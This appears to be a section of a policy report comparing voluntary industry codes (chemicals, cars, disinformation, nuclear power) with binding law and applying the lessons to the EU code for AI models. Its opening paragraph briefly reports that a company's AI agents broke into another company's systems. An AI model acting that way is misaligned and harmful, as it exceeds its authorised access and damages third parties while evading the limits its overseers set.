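Counting published policies can mislead researchers about how a company will act. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI said in response to the institute's survey that no written policy required it to notify any outside body of serious incidents, although the EU code it had signed commits companies to doing so. In July, it still notified the Commission when its agents broke into another company's systems.

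A better comparison would list what each company published before August 2025 and what it added afterwards. The result would still depend heavily on Meta, the only large Western developer to have refused the code outright. The period is also short, because since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish their frameworks whether or not they signed the EU code. That leaves about five months in which the code could have made a difference that California's law does not also explain.

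## What other industries show about voluntary codes and binding law

AI companies made their first joint promises in 2023, which is too recent to tell how such promises affect legislation in the long run. Chemical companies, carmakers and online platforms adopted voluntary codes earlier, and researchers have followed some of these codes for a decade or more. A code can replace a law, delay it or prepare it, and each would leave different evidence:

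| Relation | What happens to the law | What one would observe |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Lawmakers never adopt one | They drop a proposal and give the code as the reason |
| Delay | Lawmakers adopt one later than they otherwise would have | They wait for the code's results and act once it falls short |
| Preparation | Lawmakers build on the code | The law takes over the code's definitions, measurements or duties |

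A voluntary code can delay a law and later help to prepare it. Proving that a code replaced or delayed a law is hard, because there may never have been a majority for one. The best evidence is a draft bill or an official threat to legislate from before the companies committed to the code.

### How a code can forestall a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled how companies use voluntary restraint to stop the public from seeking a law. Campaigning for a law takes time and money. Companies can therefore forestall it by restraining themselves just enough that a campaign is no longer worth the cost. In simplified form, the public will not campaign if

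*W(law) − W(code) ≤ c*

where *W(law)* is what the law would be worth to the public, *W(code)* is what the code is worth, and *c* is the cost of campaigning.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law is worth 100 to the public and campaigning for it costs 30. A code worth 70 forestalls the law, because the public would gain only 30 more from the law and spend all of it on the campaign. A code worth 60 would not be enough. If lobbying or a foreign trade threat raises the cost of campaigning to 60, companies need to offer a code worth only 40.

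Maxwell and colleagues found that forestalling a law with a voluntary code can leave everyone better off. In the example, a successful campaign for the law would leave the public with 70 after costs, so the public does better with a code worth 72. The companies also gain if the code costs them less than the law would have.

This result assumes a fixed cost of campaigning. If the cost rises from 30 to 60, accepting the weaker code is still the public's best choice, but the public ends up with 40 instead of 70. The result also assumes that people know what the code is worth. If campaigning costs 30 and people believe the code is worth 70 when it delivers only 45, they will not campaign, although a campaign would have left them 25 better off.

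To test the model, Maxwell and colleagues studied companies' releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut releases when the threat grew. This fits the model, but companies can have other reasons to pollute less. Innes and Sam (2008) mention avoiding lawsuits, deterring boycotts and attracting fewer inspections. Signatories of the EU code also hope for lighter scrutiny.

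A government may also promote a voluntary agreement because it cannot get a law passed. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) models such agreements as weak tools that governments may use when political opposition rules out environmental taxes. In that case the agreement does not prevent a binding measure, because none was on its way.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

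In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The main US trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety practices that every member had to adopt. Jennifer Nash notes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that people distrust or consider unsafe.

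The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify how much pollution a company had to cut. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year. A board member described the industry association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

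King and Lenox compared members of the programme with other US chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, using the emissions reports that factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's total with the level expected for its size and type of production.

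Members were dirtier than comparable companies in 1990, and in the main analysis they then improved more slowly. A stricter analysis, which controlled for fixed differences between companies, found no statistically significant effect, so King and Lenox warned against concluding that the programme had made its members worse. Neither analysis found that it had improved their performance.

The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Progress sped up after 1990, mostly among non-members. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have helped indirectly by drawing attention to companies outside it. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier at the start.

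King and Lenox attribute the result to two weaknesses in codes without penalties. Poor performers have a reason to join because membership hides how they differ from the rest (adverse selection), and after joining they can do less than they promised (moral hazard). *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds free riding, where a company benefits from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it.

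The study measured only emissions, so it cannot show whether Responsible Care kept any law from passing. It does suggest that a long, detailed code may do very little for the public. Outsiders could discover this only because a law had already forced factories to publish their emissions.

The association later tightened the programme. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that an industry representative responded to the research by citing a new management system and a mandatory security programme that third parties verified.

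### The carmakers' agreement of 1998

European carmakers provide better evidence on delay, because both the threat of a law and the later law are on record. In the mid-1990s the EU's environment ministers wanted new cars to emit no more than 120 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre on average. *Beyond Voluntary* (Milor, 2025) reconstructs what happened next, using the archives of the French carmaker PSA, which include papers of the carmakers' association, ACEA.

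In 1997 ACEA offered to reach 155 grams by 2005. That figure was based on an outdated test that gave lower readings, and was equivalent to about 169 grams under the new one. The Commission rejected the offer as "business as usual". At a workshop in Strasbourg in February 1998, it showed the carmakers ideas for a directive that included financial penalties and sales bans, and told them it could not accept anything above 140 grams under the new test. Within weeks, ACEA agreed to that figure for 2008, a cut of 25% from 1995.

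Carmakers made a better offer when a law seemed closer, as the forestalling model predicts. But Milor found that the Commission's industry department wanted a voluntary agreement from the start and was ready to give up the 120-gram target. Both sides also wanted to keep the European Parliament out, since carmakers expected it to demand 90 grams. Milor therefore attributes the agreement more to the department's manoeuvring than to the carmakers' power. The archives give only the industry's side, and the Commission's files are still closed.

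ACEA said its commitment was a "complete and sufficient substitute for all new regulatory measures" on carbon dioxide, as long as its members honoured it. The commitment was collective and ACEA gave the Commission only combined figures, so no single company could fail to meet it.

The carmakers missed the target, achieving about 70% of the promised cut. Their new cars averaged 153.4 grams of CO2 per kilometre in 2008, according to the European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010). More than seven of the 17 grams they had saved since 2000 came in 2007 and 2008, after the Commission announced that it would propose binding limits. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), by the campaign group Transport & Environment, attributes the fuel-saving models of that time to the coming law, but also to record oil prices and new car taxes.

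The EU adopted the binding limits in April 2009. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set an average of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre, phased in by 2015, and 95 grams from 2020. Each manufacturer received its own target and had to pay for exceeding it. The European Commission's *Cars and vans* page gives the current rate as €95 per car for every gram over the target, so a company that sells a million cars and exceeds its target by two grams owes €190 million.

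Tietge, Dornoff and Mock (2024), in *CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in Europe*, calculated how fast emissions changed in each period:

| Period | Rule in place or approaching | Average change per year (g/km) |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2007 | Voluntary commitment | −1.9 |
| From 2008 until carmakers met the 2015 target | Binding limit of 130 | −4.9 |
| After that, until 2019 | No stricter limit before 2020 | +0.7 |
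| 2019 to 2020 | Binding limit of 95 | −14 |

The improvement after 2008 is not conclusive by itself, because the financial crisis and government scrappage schemes also led people to buy smaller cars. The later periods strengthen the case, because progress stopped when no stricter limit was near and resumed when the next one arrived, which a single recession cannot explain. These are laboratory figures, however, and emissions on the road can be higher.

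The agreement delayed binding limits by up to eleven years. The delay may have been shorter, because national governments had already rejected two proposals for carbon-based car taxes, and a directive could have failed too. In 2001 ACEA made another voluntary agreement, on pedestrian safety, which the EU replaced with a directive after two years. The carbon dioxide agreement also helped prepare for binding limits, since the 2009 law built on a system the EU had set up in 2000 to monitor emissions from new cars.

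Carmakers kept lobbying and winning concessions after the EU made emissions limits binding. In 2025 the EU let them average their emissions over three years instead of meeting the target annually. That December, the Commission proposed replacing the 100% cut planned for 2035 with a 90% cut and requiring carmakers to offset the remaining emissions.

### The EU's disinformation code

The EU's code on disinformation is the closest precedent for the code on AI models, because it too was later tied to a binding law. Online platforms and advertisers agreed the first version in 2018. The European Commission found shortcomings and issued guidance in 2021, and in 2022, 34 signatories presented a stronger version with 44 commitments and 128 measures. Signatories could still choose which measures to accept.

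*But did they really?* analysed the reports that platforms published in early 2023 under the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation. It found that the platforms had only partly complied with the code and that some figures in the reports were missing or unreliable. X left the code that year, after Elon Musk bought the company.

The code then gained legal weight under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest platforms to reduce the risks they create. Since 1 July 2025, following the code in full can count as a suitable way to do this, and independent auditors check every year whether these platforms keep the commitments they have accepted. The code is now called the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, but its text hardly changed, according to its website.

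In January 2025, before the audits began, the companies submitted new lists of the measures they accepted. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compares these with the lists from 2022. The average number of measures accepted per service fell by 31%, from 77 to 53. The number of accepted measures to support fact-checkers fell by 64%.

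| Service | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Search | 75 | 33 |
| LinkedIn | 99 | 47 |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 |
| YouTube | 77 | 58 |
| Facebook | 112 | 96 |

The European Fact-Checking Standards Network argued that YouTube could avoid an audit of its commitments by leaving them (EFCSN (2025)). The network's members benefit from such commitments, so they are not neutral, but the timing supports their argument. Google, Microsoft and TikTok instead said the measures on political advertising no longer applied because they had banned such advertising. LinkedIn said fact-checking measures were disproportionate to its risks, although its own assessment had rated the risk of election misinformation as high. The political climate had also changed. That same month, Meta announced the end of its US fact-checking programme.

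The code therefore helped prepare for enforcement under the DSA, but companies reduced their commitments before auditors could check them. TikTok made some of its remaining fact-checking commitments conditional on similar services keeping theirs, so one company's withdrawal could lead to another's.

The code still produced some things that the law did not. Democracy Reporting International, itself a signatory, notes that the platforms' reports under the code were the only source of figures on how many researchers had applied for data and how many had received it. WhatsApp and Messenger also accepted measures against misinformation, although the DSA did not, in principle, cover them. Fact-checkers have benefited less. *Accountability in name only* (2026), which surveyed experts in 21 EU countries, found that fact-checkers had little insight into how their work affected platforms' decisions.

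### What the better programmes had in common

Some voluntary programmes have worked better than these. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, who co-wrote the study of Responsible Care, says that in effective programmes, campaign groups or the threat of regulation push members to comply. Someone impartial, often a third party, checks whether they do, and members have a forum for revising the rules.

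US nuclear power is the best example in this literature. Joseph Rees, a scholar who studied its self-regulation, concluded that an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute could turn to a government regulator, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that the institute twice gave its assessments to the regulator, and that the regulator ordered a shutdown in one case.

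| Programme | Who checked | Penalty for a company that fell short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The industry institute, with a regulator behind it | The regulator could shut down a plant | Highly successful, according to Rees |
| Responsible Care, to 1996 | The companies themselves | Expulsion, which the association never used | No measurable benefit for members |
| Carmakers, 1998 to 2008 | The Commission, from combined figures | None | About 70% of the promised cut |
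| Disinformation code, 2022 to mid-2025 | Mainly the companies themselves | None | Partial compliance |

Four programmes are too few to tell which feature mattered most. Nuclear power also had fewer companies, and regulation had reduced competition among them, so they had less to lose by cooperating. But the contrast supports King and Lenox's suggestion that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people outside the industry who can investigate a company.

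The threat of a law can also fade once companies make their promise. Carmakers still feared a directive after 1998, according to Milor, but environmental groups complained that the Commission had no binding proposal ready in case the agreement failed. In the forestalling model, companies have to keep *W(code)* high only while the public could still start a campaign.

### Applying this to AI

The EU code cannot replace the AI Act, which was in force before drafting of the code began and already contained the duties in Articles 53 and 55. But the code can still prevent more detailed rules. As long as it counts as adequate, the Commission cannot fall back on imposing common rules, and legislators are less likely to tighten the Act if they believe the code is working. The code may also lay the groundwork for the harmonised standard that is due to replace it.

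On paper, the EU's arrangement resembles the nuclear industry's more than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, because it combines outside evaluation with a regulator that can impose penalties. But the nuclear regulator's power mattered because the regulator was prepared to close a plant, and the AI Office has not yet announced any use of its stronger powers.

Another danger, as the disinformation code suggests, is that companies may drop commitments that are becoming enforceable. Large developers have not done this with the AI code. They can drop only whole chapters, and their legal duties would remain. They may find it easier to seek weaker measures when the AI Office next reviews the code.

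No federal law backed the White House commitments of 2023. The lack of such a law in December 2026 does not prove that the commitments prevented one. Congress has moved slowly on AI, so Lyon's model may fit better, and the White House may have settled for promises because it could not obtain binding rules.

Voluntary action helped prepare a state law in California, where SB 53 built on the companies' own safety frameworks. In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI proposed voluntary cooperation in exchange for relief from state laws, which was an open attempt to replace those laws.

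Federal preemption would also change the cost of campaigning. Suppose a campaign for a strict law costs 30 in California and 60 in Congress, again with invented numbers. While states can act, companies must offer a code worth 70 to forestall a law worth 100. If Congress bars states from acting, a code worth 40 is enough.

### Where the comparison fails

The carmakers' failure was easy to see because they had promised to reach a specific number by a set date. No comparable number exists for the risk from an AI model, and the EU code's drafters dropped the indicators that might have partly substituted for one. If the code turned out to be much weaker than it seemed, the public might not find out for years.

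AI also changes faster. Carmakers had ten years to meet their target, and their average emissions changed by a few grams a year, so the EU could wait for the result and then legislate. Developers release new models every few months. An eleven-year delay would span many generations of models, and even a two-year delay could leave the most important ones without binding rules.

The harms also differ. Excess emissions from cars build up gradually, and a later law can still limit the total. Some of the dangers in the code's safety chapter, such as help with a biological weapon, could cause irreversible damage in a single event. Trying a voluntary code first and legislating if it fails is reasonable for gradual harms, but much riskier when a single failure could be catastrophic.

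Having few companies helped in nuclear power, and frontier AI also has few, but they compete fiercely. A nuclear operator that spent more on safety did not expect to lose customers to a less careful rival, whereas AI developers have cited this kind of competition as a reason for weakening their promises to stop.
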